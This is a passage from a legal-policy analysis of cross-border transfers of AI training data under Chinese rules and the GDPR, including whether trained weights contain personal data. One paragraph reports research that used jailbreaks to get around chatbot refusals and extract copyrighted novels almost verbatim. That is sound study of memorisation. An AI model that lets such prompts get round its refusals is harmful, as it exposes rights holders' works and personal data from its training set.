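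Sensitive information is information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, such as biometric, medical and financial details, and anything about children under 14. *数据跨境流动新规正式生效* (解, 陈 and 刘, 2024) notes that exporters need a contract or certification to transfer it even for small numbers of people. A corpus of ordinary text is likely to contain some sensitive information, because people write about their illnesses and debts.

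According to Arnold & Porter (2025), a filing lasts as long as the contract. The exporter must update it if the purpose, the recipient or the location of the servers changes, but an increase in the number of people involved requires an update only if the total crosses a threshold. If Northmere moved the Beijing recordings to a new data centre, the Beijing company might therefore have to tell the authorities, whereas the EU's clauses require no filing.

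### What may leave without clearance

The March 2024 provisions exempt several kinds of export from all three routes:

- Data from international trade, cross-border transport, academic cooperation, multinational manufacturing or marketing, if they contain no personal information or important data.
- Personal information that a company collected abroad, brought to China for processing and sends out again, if the processing added no Chinese personal information or important data.
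- Personal information needed for a contract with the person, such as an online purchase, a payment, a flight or a visa application.
- Staff information needed for cross-border personnel management under lawful labour rules or collective contracts.
- Personal information needed in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property.
- Data in the sectors that a free-trade zone's negative list covers, if the data are not on the list.

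China's exemption for data collected abroad matters for labelling. Northmere would need a European transfer tool to send European conversations to a labelling firm in Chengdu, but the firm could return the rated conversations without Chinese clearance. EU regulators, by contrast, count such a return by a European processor as a transfer. The Chengdu firm could lose the exemption if the returned files also contained its raters' names or keystroke logs, because it would have added Chinese personal information.

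The contract exemption is unlikely to cover training. A Chinese user's messages may have to go abroad for a foreign chatbot to answer them, but the chatbot can answer without anyone training a later model on them. 段, 王 and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, reason similarly in *千山叠璋，百川赴海* that loyalty schemes are seldom necessary to a customer's purchase.

The exemptions remove only the export procedure. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Further Clarifications on Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025), the exporter still has to tell people about the export, obtain their separate consent where the law requires it, and assess the impact on them.

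### The security assessment step by step

The CAC's 2022 measures, as amended in 2024, still govern the procedure. Stanford's DigiChina project translated them as *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022).

1. The exporter assesses the export itself. It examines whether the purpose, scope and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, and how large and sensitive the dataset is. It also considers the risks to national security, the public interest and individuals, and whether the recipient can keep its promises.
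2. It files an application form, its self-assessment and the contract it intends to sign with the recipient. The contract has to state where and for how long the recipient will keep the data, what happens to them afterwards, and what limits apply to passing them on.
3. The provincial office has five working days to check that the papers are complete. The CAC then has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
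4. The CAC reviews the application with the relevant ministries and specialist bodies. It looks at the same points as the exporter and also at the destination's laws and security environment, and at whether the recipient's protection meets Chinese standards.
5. It decides within 45 working days of accepting the application, or later if the case is complicated. An exporter that disagrees may ask for a second review within 15 working days, and the result of that review is final.

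An approval lasts three years, and the exporter can ask for three more if nothing has changed that would require a new application. Translations of the rule differ on when the exporter must apply. Arnold & Porter write that it must do so within the last 60 working days of the approval, while Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, which translates official answers from April 2025, gives the deadline as at least 60 working days before expiry. An exporter therefore has good reason to ask its provincial office early.

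Changes that require a new assessment during the three years include a new purpose, a new type of data, a longer storage period, a change in the recipient's ownership, and a change in the destination's law that affects the security of the data. The CAC can also stop an approved export that no longer meets the conditions.

These rules would be stricter for Northmere than the EU's Module One clauses, because the CAC reviews the stated purpose before the data leave China and can object that it is too broad. If the Beijing exporter declared only one voice model as the purpose and Northmere wants to train another product on the recordings, the exporter has to apply again. But the CAC relies on the exporter to report the change, and the exporter may not know about it.

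According to the translated answers, the CAC had completed 298 assessments by March 2025. It rejected seven (15.9%) of the 44 that involved important data. Those 44 applications listed 509 items of important data, of which the CAC approved 325, so an exporter may get clearance for part of a dataset and have to remove the rest.

### Who answers for what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) judges the risks of large or sensitive data exports, whereas the EU's standard contractual clauses leave that judgement to the exporter. The CAC examines a particular dataset, recipient and purpose, while the European Commission assesses a whole country when it makes an adequacy decision. China's contract route is closer to the EU's because the exporter assesses the risks itself, including those posed by the foreign legal system, but in China it must also file the assessment.

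In flow (d), the Beijing company is responsible for the accuracy of its application, for informing the speakers and for choosing a recipient that can protect the recordings, even after the export is approved. Northmere Inc. is responsible for what it promised in the contract. Chinese law separately forbids the exporter to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. The CAC cannot inspect a data centre in the United States, but it can halt further exports and add a foreign organisation to a list of those barred from receiving Chinese personal information.

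Reviewing data before export suits a training corpus because the developer may need to receive it only once. The CAC can make the exporter remove names or shorten the storage period while the recordings are still in Beijing. The three-year limit has little effect once an approved corpus has left, because expiry stops new deliveries but does not by itself recall earlier ones.

### Necessity and separate consent

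Since 2025 the CAC has published several sets of questions and answers on how it applies these rules. In the April 2025 set, it explained that it tests necessity by considering whether the activity requires the export, whether it requires information about that many people, and whether it requires each item of data. The exporter also has to limit storage to the shortest period that the purpose requires.

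For Northmere's voice model, the speakers' names and telephone numbers would probably fail the test, because the model learns from sound. Their ages and home regions might pass if Northmere wants to check that the model understands older people or a particular dialect. The number of speakers is harder to defend. A developer can nearly always show that more data improve a model a little, and the CAC has not published a rule on how much improvement would make data from another 10,000 people necessary. The CAC could also ask why Northmere cannot train the model in China.

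The latest set of questions and answers appeared on 24 July 2026, according to Mok (2026) in *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security*. It mainly concerns staff and recruitment. Li (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that the CAC explained what a valid separate consent must contain, how to test whether a company needs to send job applicants' CVs abroad, and when it will renew an approval. None of this mentions AI, but the points on consent and renewal apply to any exporter that relies on consent or an approval.

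Separate consent means that a person agrees specifically to the export, not just to a long set of terms that includes it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the exporter must first tell the person who the recipient is and how to contact it, why and how it will use the information, what kinds of information it will receive, and how to exercise rights against it. A speaker who agreed in 2023 to help a Beijing company improve its dictation software has not agreed to have her voice sent to Northmere. The company would have to ask for her consent, and leave her recording out if it could not find her.

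Li also describes rules that took effect on 1 September 2026 and let companies that process information on fewer than 100,000 people use simpler notices and consent procedures and carry out compliance audits less often. A small recording company could qualify, but it would still need an export route for sensitive recordings.

The consent rule is much harder to meet for web data than for recordings. Song (2026) observes in *Legal risks and regulatory paths for cross-border flow of Generative AI data* that developers often cannot obtain consent from everyone in a training set because the sources are too complex. Unlike the recording company, which met its speakers, a developer that has crawled Chinese forums does not know who wrote most of the posts. The thresholds also make no exception for information that people have already published.

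### How data become important

An exporter cannot always tell whether its data are important, because the definition is broad and ministries and local governments fill it in with standards and lists. Under the 2024 provisions, China's State Council explains, an exporter need not submit data for assessment as important data unless an authority has notified it or published a designation. Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China’s Data Security And Important Data* adds that, without such notice or designation, the CAC will not penalise an export as an illegal export of important data.

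Once an authority notifies an exporter that its data is important, or publishes that designation, the exporter has two months to apply for an assessment if it wants to continue exporting the data. The CAC has ruled out extending this deadline, according to China Briefing's *China’s Cross-Border Data Transfer*. Holders of important data must also assess their risks every year under measures that took effect on 20 August 2026, according to Huanqiu's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026).

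This protection favors developers who export data early. If a company sent a text corpus abroad in March and a ministry designated the same material as important in June, the March export would remain lawful and the designation would affect only later deliveries. The delay matters little to the state for data that change every month, such as traffic records, but a model may already have learned everything useful from a text corpus before the corpus is designated.

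### Beijing's entries for AI training data

The 2024 provisions let free-trade zones, which have lighter economic rules, publish negative lists for particular sectors. Data in those sectors may leave China without any of the three routes if they are not on the list. Beijing's lists include AI training data as a separate sector, alongside others such as cars and medicines.

The first version is the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024; roughly, "data export list, 2024 edition"). In May 2026 the city issued its successor, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, which is titled the 2025 edition. Both define AI training data as the personal information and important data in the samples used to train a machine-learning model. Both cover text, speech and images but expressly exclude video.

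Two entries for important data appear in both versions, and each requires a security assessment:

- High-value sensitive data that relate to the industry's competitiveness and arise in research and design. The examples are algorithm source code, data on key components, control programs, foundation model data, data-mining results and test data.
- Audio, images and text whose content could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone leaked, altered or misused them. The entry includes data on particular fields, groups or regions that reach a certain precision and scale.

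The 2024 list also had an entry for data subject to export controls or restrictions on technology exports, which cited codes in China's catalogue of controlled technologies. The 2026 list replaces this entry with a note referring exporters to the export-control and foreign-trade laws. The change has limited effect because those laws apply anyway. The laws could matter for a voice model because the controlled technologies that 段 and colleagues list include speech synthesis designed for Chinese and for minority languages. Recordings of speakers are not a controlled technology, but the software that a Beijing company uses to process them might be.

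The entries for personal information have the same thresholds in both versions:

| Data in the training set | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, for model training, algorithm development or product testing | Sensitive information on 50,000 people or more | Sensitive information on 10,000 to just under 50,000 people |
| Images, for the same uses | Sensitive information on 50,000 people or more | Sensitive information on 10,000 to just under 50,000 people |
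| Text, for the same uses | Sensitive information on 100,000 people or more | Sensitive information on 10,000 to just under 100,000 people |
| Audio, images or text, for any other use | Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to just under 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 |

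For audio, the information includes labels such as the speaker's province, ethnicity and sex. The exporter must also prepare the data according to China's basic security requirements for generative AI services. According to 段 and colleagues' summary of these requirements, the exporter must be able to trace the material's source, keep records of permission, and have consent or another legal ground for any personal information.

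Read literally, the list has two gaps that favour exporters. It omits sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people in a training set, and non-sensitive information exported for training, whatever the number of people. The second gap may be an oversight. It would let a company send text about several million people abroad for training without clearance, though sending the same text for another purpose would require an assessment. Beijing's 2024 classification rules put an upper limit on this gap, because they treat non-sensitive information on more than 10 million people as important data.

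An exporter must apply on the city's platform to have its data treated as off the list, submitting a signed commitment and any documents it has on its security. District officials review the file within ten working days, and city departments then examine it together, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's guide for applicants, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）申报指南（2026版）* (2026). The filing is valid for three years, according to Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones*.

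The 2026 edition changed who can use the list far more than it changed the AI entries. Only companies in the free-trade zone could use the 2024 version, so a recording company had to register there to benefit. The current version applies across the whole city and covers nine sectors instead of five, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026).

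### Flow (d) with 30,000 speakers

Suppose the Beijing company has recorded 30,000 people, each labelled by home province and ethnicity, and wants to send everything to Northmere this year. The company treats the recordings as sensitive because a voice can identify its owner. The national rule and the Beijing list then give different results, which depend on the number of speakers:

| Speakers | National rule | Beijing list |
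|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Standard contract or certification | No route needed once the city confirms the filing |
| 30,000 | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
| 60,000 | Security assessment | Security assessment |

With 30,000 speakers and no list, the company would submit its self-assessment and draft contract and could wait up to 57 working days for an answer, or longer if the CAC found the case complicated. Under the list, it would file with the city, sign the standard contract with Northmere, and send the recordings as soon as the contract took effect. The speakers have the same rights in both cases, but under the list no official has to consider, before the recordings leave, whether Northmere needs all 30,000 voices.

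How the recordings are classified matters even more than how many there are. If the company removed the ethnicity labels and could show that short recordings of people reading weather reports were not sensitive, 30,000 speakers would fall below the national threshold of 100,000, and the company would not need to use any of the transfer routes. But recordings of a small community in a border region might count as important data under Beijing's entry on particular groups and regions, and the company would then need a security assessment for any number of speakers.

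Transfers earlier in the same year also count. If the company had already sent recordings of 25,000 other people to a Japanese client in March, its total would be 55,000, and it would need an assessment even under the Beijing list.

### Training data for self-driving cars

The Shanghai Municipal Government's 2026 *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）* includes reference rules for classifying data in sectors that have no national standard. Under connected cars, these give training data for self-driving models used in research and production as an example of important data, with no minimum number of vehicles or people. Under AI services, the rules also list training data, source code and control programs that may affect national security or the public interest.

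The classification differs from Shanghai's negative list, which covers only reinsurance, international shipping, trade and commerce, and meteorology. The list does not cover AI, so a Shanghai developer cannot use it to export a training corpus more easily. However, the measures allow the city to apply lists that other regions have published, so a developer could ask to use Beijing's AI entries.

Beijing's 2026 list has a separate, more detailed section on self-driving cars. It treats training images, records of drivers' decisions and planning datasets as important data if they are highly valuable and bear on the industry's competitiveness or safety. A company that sends personal information abroad to train self-driving models needs an assessment once the data covers 50,000 people for sensitive information, or 1 million owners for non-sensitive information. The list exempts data from road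 tests in the city's demonstration zone if the company has processed the data as the authorities require and filed under the list.

Both cities refer to national guidelines on exporting car data, which eight ministries issued for 2026. According to Mondaq, the guidelines define which activities count as exports and sharpen the criteria for important data. Car data therefore has the most specific rules of any training data in China. This is understandable, because car cameras record faces, number plates and sometimes the surroundings of military sites. A voice or text corpus may contain equally revealing details, but officials cannot recognise them as easily from the file type.

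### Chinese developers that train abroad

Chinese developers export training data too. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, but they can send pre-training data abroad, train models on computers there and bring the weights back to China. Geopolitechs (2024) described this method when Beijing published its first list, and expected the relaxed thresholds to attract companies that needed to train this way.

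In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to take the model back to China.

China's rules apply to providing data abroad by any means, including carrying it by hand. Under the CAC's guide for applicants, a company exports data when it sends abroad data that it collected or generated in its Chinese operations. 段 and colleagues list training on overseas servers, hiring foreign labellers and fine-tuning through a foreign company's closed model as practices that may qualify. Chinese law is broader here than the EU's criteria, under which a company's staff could probably take drives to its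 own servers in Malaysia without making a transfer.

Whether the trip needed clearance depends on what was on the drives:

- If the files contained no personal information or important data, the employer could send them freely.
- If the company had collected the material abroad and only cleaned it in China, the exemption for foreign data would apply. Mixing in Chinese web pages with personal information would end it.
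- If the images showed identifiable people in China, a company registered in Beijing might use the city's thresholds for images, after filing.
- The video clips would fall outside the AI entries in any case, so the national thresholds would apply to them.
- If the spreadsheets contained important data, the employer would need a security assessment, however few people they described.

A developer that trains in this way faces the same problem as Northmere with its web crawl. It must know what is in the corpus before it can tell which rule applies, and few developers can count the people mentioned in billions of pages. Bringing the weights back to China is easier, since these rules govern what leaves the country. The model itself may later become an export, however. 段 and colleagues think that a competitive Beijing company that deploys its model on foreign servers may be exporting important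 data, because the list includes foundation model data.

### A privacy law or a security control

The Personal Information Protection Law resembles the GDPR in its definition of personal information, legal grounds for using it, individual rights and standard contract for exports. Song describes the GDPR's wider influence as the "Brussels effect", in which other countries adopt EU rules because the EU market is so large. On this reading, the export routes are meant to protect the speakers in flow (d), and the CAC does a job that European law leaves mainly to exporters and courts.

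The opposing reading starts from important data, a category that protects the state and the economy. The CAC's explanation of the system refers to national security and public policy, and Song, of the People's Public Security University law school, treats moving training data as a question of data sovereignty. She recommends keeping data that concern national security out of cross-border training. She also finds the existing rules badly suited to generative AI, because officials designed the data classification system mainly for structured records and the 2024 provisions contain nothing specific to training sets.

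In *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, Li and Chen (2024) argue that China used the GDPR as a template, but for its own political and economic aims, so the two systems may agree on principles and still diverge in practice. They compare this to a spacecraft that swings past a planet to gain speed for its own journey.

The thresholds give some support to the reading of these rules as security measures. The export procedure a company must follow depends on how many people it recorded, although a speaker's interest in her own voice does not. Numbers matter more to a state that worries about what a foreign government could learn from a million of its citizens' records. Officials may also have set thresholds because they could not review every small export. Even so, the privacy rules affect small datasets. Under the national rule, a company that wants to send 500 sensitive recordings abroad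 needs a contract that protects the speakers, even if the recordings contain no important data.

If all 60,000 speakers read an honest notice and agreed to the export, EU law would permit some transfers on the basis of their explicit consent, even without another transfer tool. In China, the company would still need an assessment, and the CAC could refuse the export because of a national security risk that the speakers cannot waive. Beijing's entry on competitiveness goes further, because it can restrict source code and test data that contain no personal information. For the large and varied corpora used to train frontier models, reading China's rules as security measures therefore predicts better which exports the state will stop, while the privacy rules mostly determine what the exporter must tell people first.

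## Whether anonymised data and trained weights fall under the rules

The GDPR's transfer rules apply only to personal data, whereas China's category of important data can include data that isn't about any person, and an American rule on bulk data covers even anonymised records. If the German forum company could anonymise its archive before the sale, or if Northmere's finished weights contain no personal data, the exporter would need no transfer tool under the GDPR. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their data or weights are anonymous.

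### Who has to be able to identify the person

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) divide the legal test into two questions. The first is whether the information relates to a person. If it does, the second is whether someone can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require a name. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both.

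Data can be anonymous if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, even if it is not zero. That likelihood depends on what the data contain, what other information someone could obtain, and how much time, money and technology the search would take. The CJEU does not count a method of identification that the law forbids, but the EDPB would count it if there were evidence that nobody enforces the ban. A contractual promise is weaker than a legal ban and can only support technical measures. The forum company therefore cannot make its archive anonymous by having Northmere Inc. promise never to look anyone up.

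On 4 September 2025, the CJEU settled the long-unclear question of whose ability to identify people mattered in *EDPS v SRB*, the judgment that Constantin applied to OpenAI's human reviewers. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It collected their comments and passed some to its adviser Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the SRB could trace back to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, according to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the CJEU then set that judgment aside.

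The CJEU held that a comment relates to its author because it expresses the author's thinking, which is also true of most forum posts. Coded comments are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify who wrote them. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* contrasts this with the earlier assumption that such data are personal for everyone as long as anyone holds the key, and suggests that some pseudonymised training data may now fall outside the GDPR.

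The SRB still lost, because the duty to inform people depends on the sender's position. But the judgment did not concern exports, so it did not settle whose position decides whether Chapter V applies when training data is sent abroad. A forum company could send a coded archive to California without a transfer tool if the recipient's position decides, but not if the sender's does.

Whether data is personal seems better judged from the sender's position than the recipient's. Chapter V imposes its duty on the exporter, just as the duty to inform falls on whoever collects the data, and the exporter knows who the people are when it sends the file. Transfer law also exists partly because foreign authorities may access data, and the EDPB lists foreign intelligence agencies among those whose ability to identify people may count. However, standard clauses oblige an importer to answer requests from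 people it may be unable to identify. No court has yet settled the question, so an exporter that relied on the recipient's position would be taking a risk.

The relationship between the parties settles some of Northmere's cases anyway. Data that is personal for a client is also personal for its processor, so conversations without names are still personal data for the Kenyan contractor in flow (e) if Northmere Ireland can trace them to accounts. For an independent recipient, such as a research institute that receives coded hospital records for its own studies, the test is whether the recipient itself can identify people. Northmere Inc. is an independent recipient in flow (c), but it could probably obtain the key because it owns the company that holds it.

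### Three tests for a dataset

To check whether data are anonymous, the EDPB proposes three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** No combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference.** Nobody can deduce something specific and meaningful about a person that depends on that person's own data.

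Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the company has to check whether the failure makes a person identifiable.

The forum archive would probably fail the first two tests, even with random numbers in place of user names. Twenty years of posts under one number will usually describe only one person. Even if the company broke the connection between posts, a search engine would still lead from a post to its author on the live forum. The EDPB expects AI agents to make such searches easier. One identifiable person is enough to bring the whole archive under the GDPR, unless the company can separate the personal records and treat them differently.

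Anonymising data is itself processing and needs a legal basis. It also matters where the company does it, because if Northmere Inc. anonymised the archive after it arrived in California, the personal data would already have been transferred.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission tried to settle in legislation whose perspective determines whether data is personal. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Information would not be personal for a company that lacked the means to identify the person. It also would not become personal for that company merely because a later recipient had those means. The second rule would have helped a developer that bought a coded dataset and built a product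 on it, even if its customers could recognise someone.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, had removed the new definition from their draft by February 2026 (IAPP, *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). Europe's data protection regulators had objected that it would narrow the GDPR. On 21 October, the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

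The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), moves far from the Commission's position. Under its explanatory text, impersonal data may become personal, for both the sender and the recipient, once a company gives them to someone who can identify the people. The EDPB would issue an opinion on which techniques work. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's May text for dropping most of the Commission's GDPR reforms. Truth on the Market had warned earlier that the regulators would read any new exemptions narrowly.

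The Council kept the other main idea for AI, a new Article 88 bis under which companies may rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or run AI. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), many developers already do this on disputed legal ground. People would keep a right to object. The article would make it easier to show that training is lawful, but it would not replace a transfer tool. The Commission left Chapter V alone, and the Council's June draft makes only a small change to it, for cooperation between tax authorities.

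None of this is law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The three institutions then have to negotiate a common text. In early October the groups in Parliament were still far apart, as Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported. (The part of the Omnibus that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act is a separate law, in force since July 2026, and does not change the GDPR's definitions.)

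In its June draft, the Council also accepts that an AI model may retain personal data, and that a developer may find sensitive information "memorised" in it.

### Hamburg and the EDPB on what weights contain

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued the opposite in July 2024, in a discussion paper titled *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. A language model works with tokens, fragments of text often shorter than a word, and training adjusts weights that capture how tokens tend to follow one another. A fragment of a surname does not identify anyone, and unlike a customer number, it does not point to a record kept elsewhere. The commissioner also reasoned that when a chatbot says something true about a person, this does not prove that the model stored the fact, because likely word sequences are sometimes true by chance.

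The commissioner therefore concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The commissioner also concluded that another company may lawfully use a finished model even if its developer broke the law during training.

In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to examine each one. A model is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it and that a user could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. To support a claim of anonymity, the developer has to document how it filtered the data, what it did in training to limit memorisation,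 and how the model withstood known attacks. The EDPB also held that a model built to reproduce particular people, such as one that imitates someone's voice, cannot be anonymous.

Hamburg's regulator examined the form in which weights hold information, while the EDPB examined what people can get out of them. The EDPB's approach fits the identifiability test better, because whether a file is personal data has never depended on its form. Like weights, an encrypted customer list contains no legible names, yet it is personal data for anyone with the key. But Hamburg's technical point matters, since most training text leaves no recoverable trace, and only experiments can show how much does.

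The EDPB's third criterion suggests how to run such an experiment. To find out whether a deduction about John Smith depends on his data, one compares the result from the full dataset with the result from a copy without his records. If a model trained without his posts makes the same guess, the guess came from general knowledge. If only the model trained on his posts can make it, that model contains information about him. The EDPB's July draft explicitly applies the criterion to models, saying that a prompt that elicits something new about a particular person may show that the model is not anonymous.

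### What researchers have extracted

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating and sometimes produced unrelated text. The researchers compared its output with several terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data without needing to know in advance what they were looking for. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal details such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

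*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) measured how much of a known text a model had retained. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this at short intervals through the text. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages more than half the time. It had memorised very little of most other books.

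Commercial chatbots have filters that should prevent this, and Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each system the opening of a book and asked it to continue, using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) where necessary, and kept asking for more as long as it complied. They recovered 95.8% of the same novel almost word for word from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 76.8% and 70.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Developers have since replaced these models, but the experiment shows that a regulator cannot work out what the weights contain from the presence of a filter on a chatbot's replies.

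A famous novel is an extreme case because the web holds many copies and quotations of it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. A model's capacity also limits how much it can memorise. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold roughly 32 gigabytes. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, so the model could store at most about one part in two thousand of it word for word.

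It is also hard to tell whether a given document was in the training corpus. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many models of up to a billion weights to test how well an attacker could do this under favourable conditions. In realistic settings, their attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

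On this evidence, Northmere's weights probably contain no recoverable data about the woman who once explained on the forum how to adjust bicycle gears, but they may well contain some about a club treasurer whose phone number appears on hundreds of pages. For a dataset, the EDPB considers an attack successful even if it identifies only one person among many. If regulators apply that standard to weights, a developer that trained on a web crawl will struggle to show that its model is anonymous. A careful developer could show it for a smaller model trained on filtered and deduplicated text.

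### Courts on memorised text

The most detailed judgments on what weights contain come from copyright law. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but only reflect what they learned from their training data as a whole. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the models contained copies of them, even though the copies existed only as probabilities spread over the weights.

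The High Court in London took a different view a week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, argued that Stability had brought an unlawful copy of Getty's pictures into Britain by making the image generator Stable Diffusion available there. The judge accepted that an intangible thing can be an infringing copy, but held that the model's weights were not one because they had never stored the pictures.

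Neither judgment binds a data protection regulator, because both concern copyright, which protects works, while the GDPR protects people. The Munich reasoning still undermines Hamburg's first argument, because the lyrics also consisted of fragments with no meaning of their own. In the London judgment, the legal effect of moving weights across a border depended on what the weights contained, which shows how a court would approach flow (f).

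### Copying the weights abroad if they hold personal data

Suppose a regulator finds that Northmere's model can recite the treasurer's phone number, and that the GDPR covers what Northmere does with the model. The criteria that decide whether a flow of records is a transfer would then also apply to the weights:

| Movement of the weights | Exporter | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Northmere Inc. copies them to its own data centre in Singapore | None; they stay within one company | No |
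| Northmere Inc. copies them to a cloud provider in Singapore | Northmere Inc. | Yes |
| Northmere Ireland fine-tunes the model and sends it to its parent | Northmere Ireland | Yes |
| Northmere Inc. publishes them for anyone to download | Northmere Inc., if publishing is a transfer | Open; *Lindqvist* points to no |

Northmere Inc. could sign the processor module of the standard clauses with its cloud provider. Some terms would work well, since the provider can delete a copy of the weights completely, which is far easier than removing one post from them. Others would not, such as the requirement to describe the people whose data is transferred, because Northmere does not know who they are. It could write "persons mentioned on public web pages", which is accurate but doesn't tell anyone whether they are included.

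If a company in India queries a model that runs in Dublin and receives the treasurer's number in a reply, Northmere Ireland has disclosed personal data to a separate controller in a third country. A strict reading of the EDPB's criteria would make each such reply a transfer, so Northmere Ireland would need a transfer tool for every business customer outside the approved countries. That would be an odd result, and filtering the replies would be a more sensible remedy.

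Publishing weights is the hardest case because *Lindqvist* concerned a parish volunteer, not a company releasing a product for worldwide use. Someone who downloads the weights can do more with them than a chatbot's user can, including calculating the exact probability of any passage, as Cooper and colleagues did, and removing the model's filters. If developers have to judge anonymity from the position of everyone who will hold the data, weights that are anonymous behind a chatbot may no longer be anonymous once published.

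The Omnibus could also restrict the publication of weights, regardless of how *Lindqvist* applies. Under the Council of the EU's June draft, a developer that cannot remove memorised sensitive data without rebuilding the model may leave the data in, but must protect it from being "disclosed or otherwise made available to third parties". A developer probably could not do that after putting the weights on a public website.

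### Training in Europe and exporting the model

If the weights are anonymous, Northmere has a simple way to avoid the transfer rules. Northmere Ireland buys the forum archive and stores it in Dublin. The American parent sends over the weights of a model it has pre-trained, which is an import and needs no transfer tool. The subsidiary fine-tunes the model on the archive and sends the new weights back. The posts never leave the European Economic Area, so nobody has to assess American surveillance law or worry about the Latombe appeal. The GDPR still requires a legal basis for the training, but on Hamburg's view, even unlawful training would not make it unlawful for the parent to use the resulting model.

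This is partly what transfer law is meant to encourage. An American agency that demanded the weights would learn far less about the forum's users than it would from the archive, and European regulators could inspect the archive where it is stored. But the archive's commercial value would still reach California, without any limit on the purposes for which the parent may use it. The arrangement would not help someone who objected to the sale because she did not want her writing to train a commercial product. Her protection depends on whether the training itself is lawful.

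The workaround is cheapest for fine-tuning, which needs only a fraction of the computing that pre-training does. Memorisation is a particular risk in fine-tuning, because developers may run a small dataset through the model several times. Northmere Ireland would therefore need evidence for its claim that the adjusted weights are anonymous.

The strongest evidence comes from differential privacy, a method of training that limits mathematically how much any one record can affect the result. Let D be the training set and D′ the same set with one record removed. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

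P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

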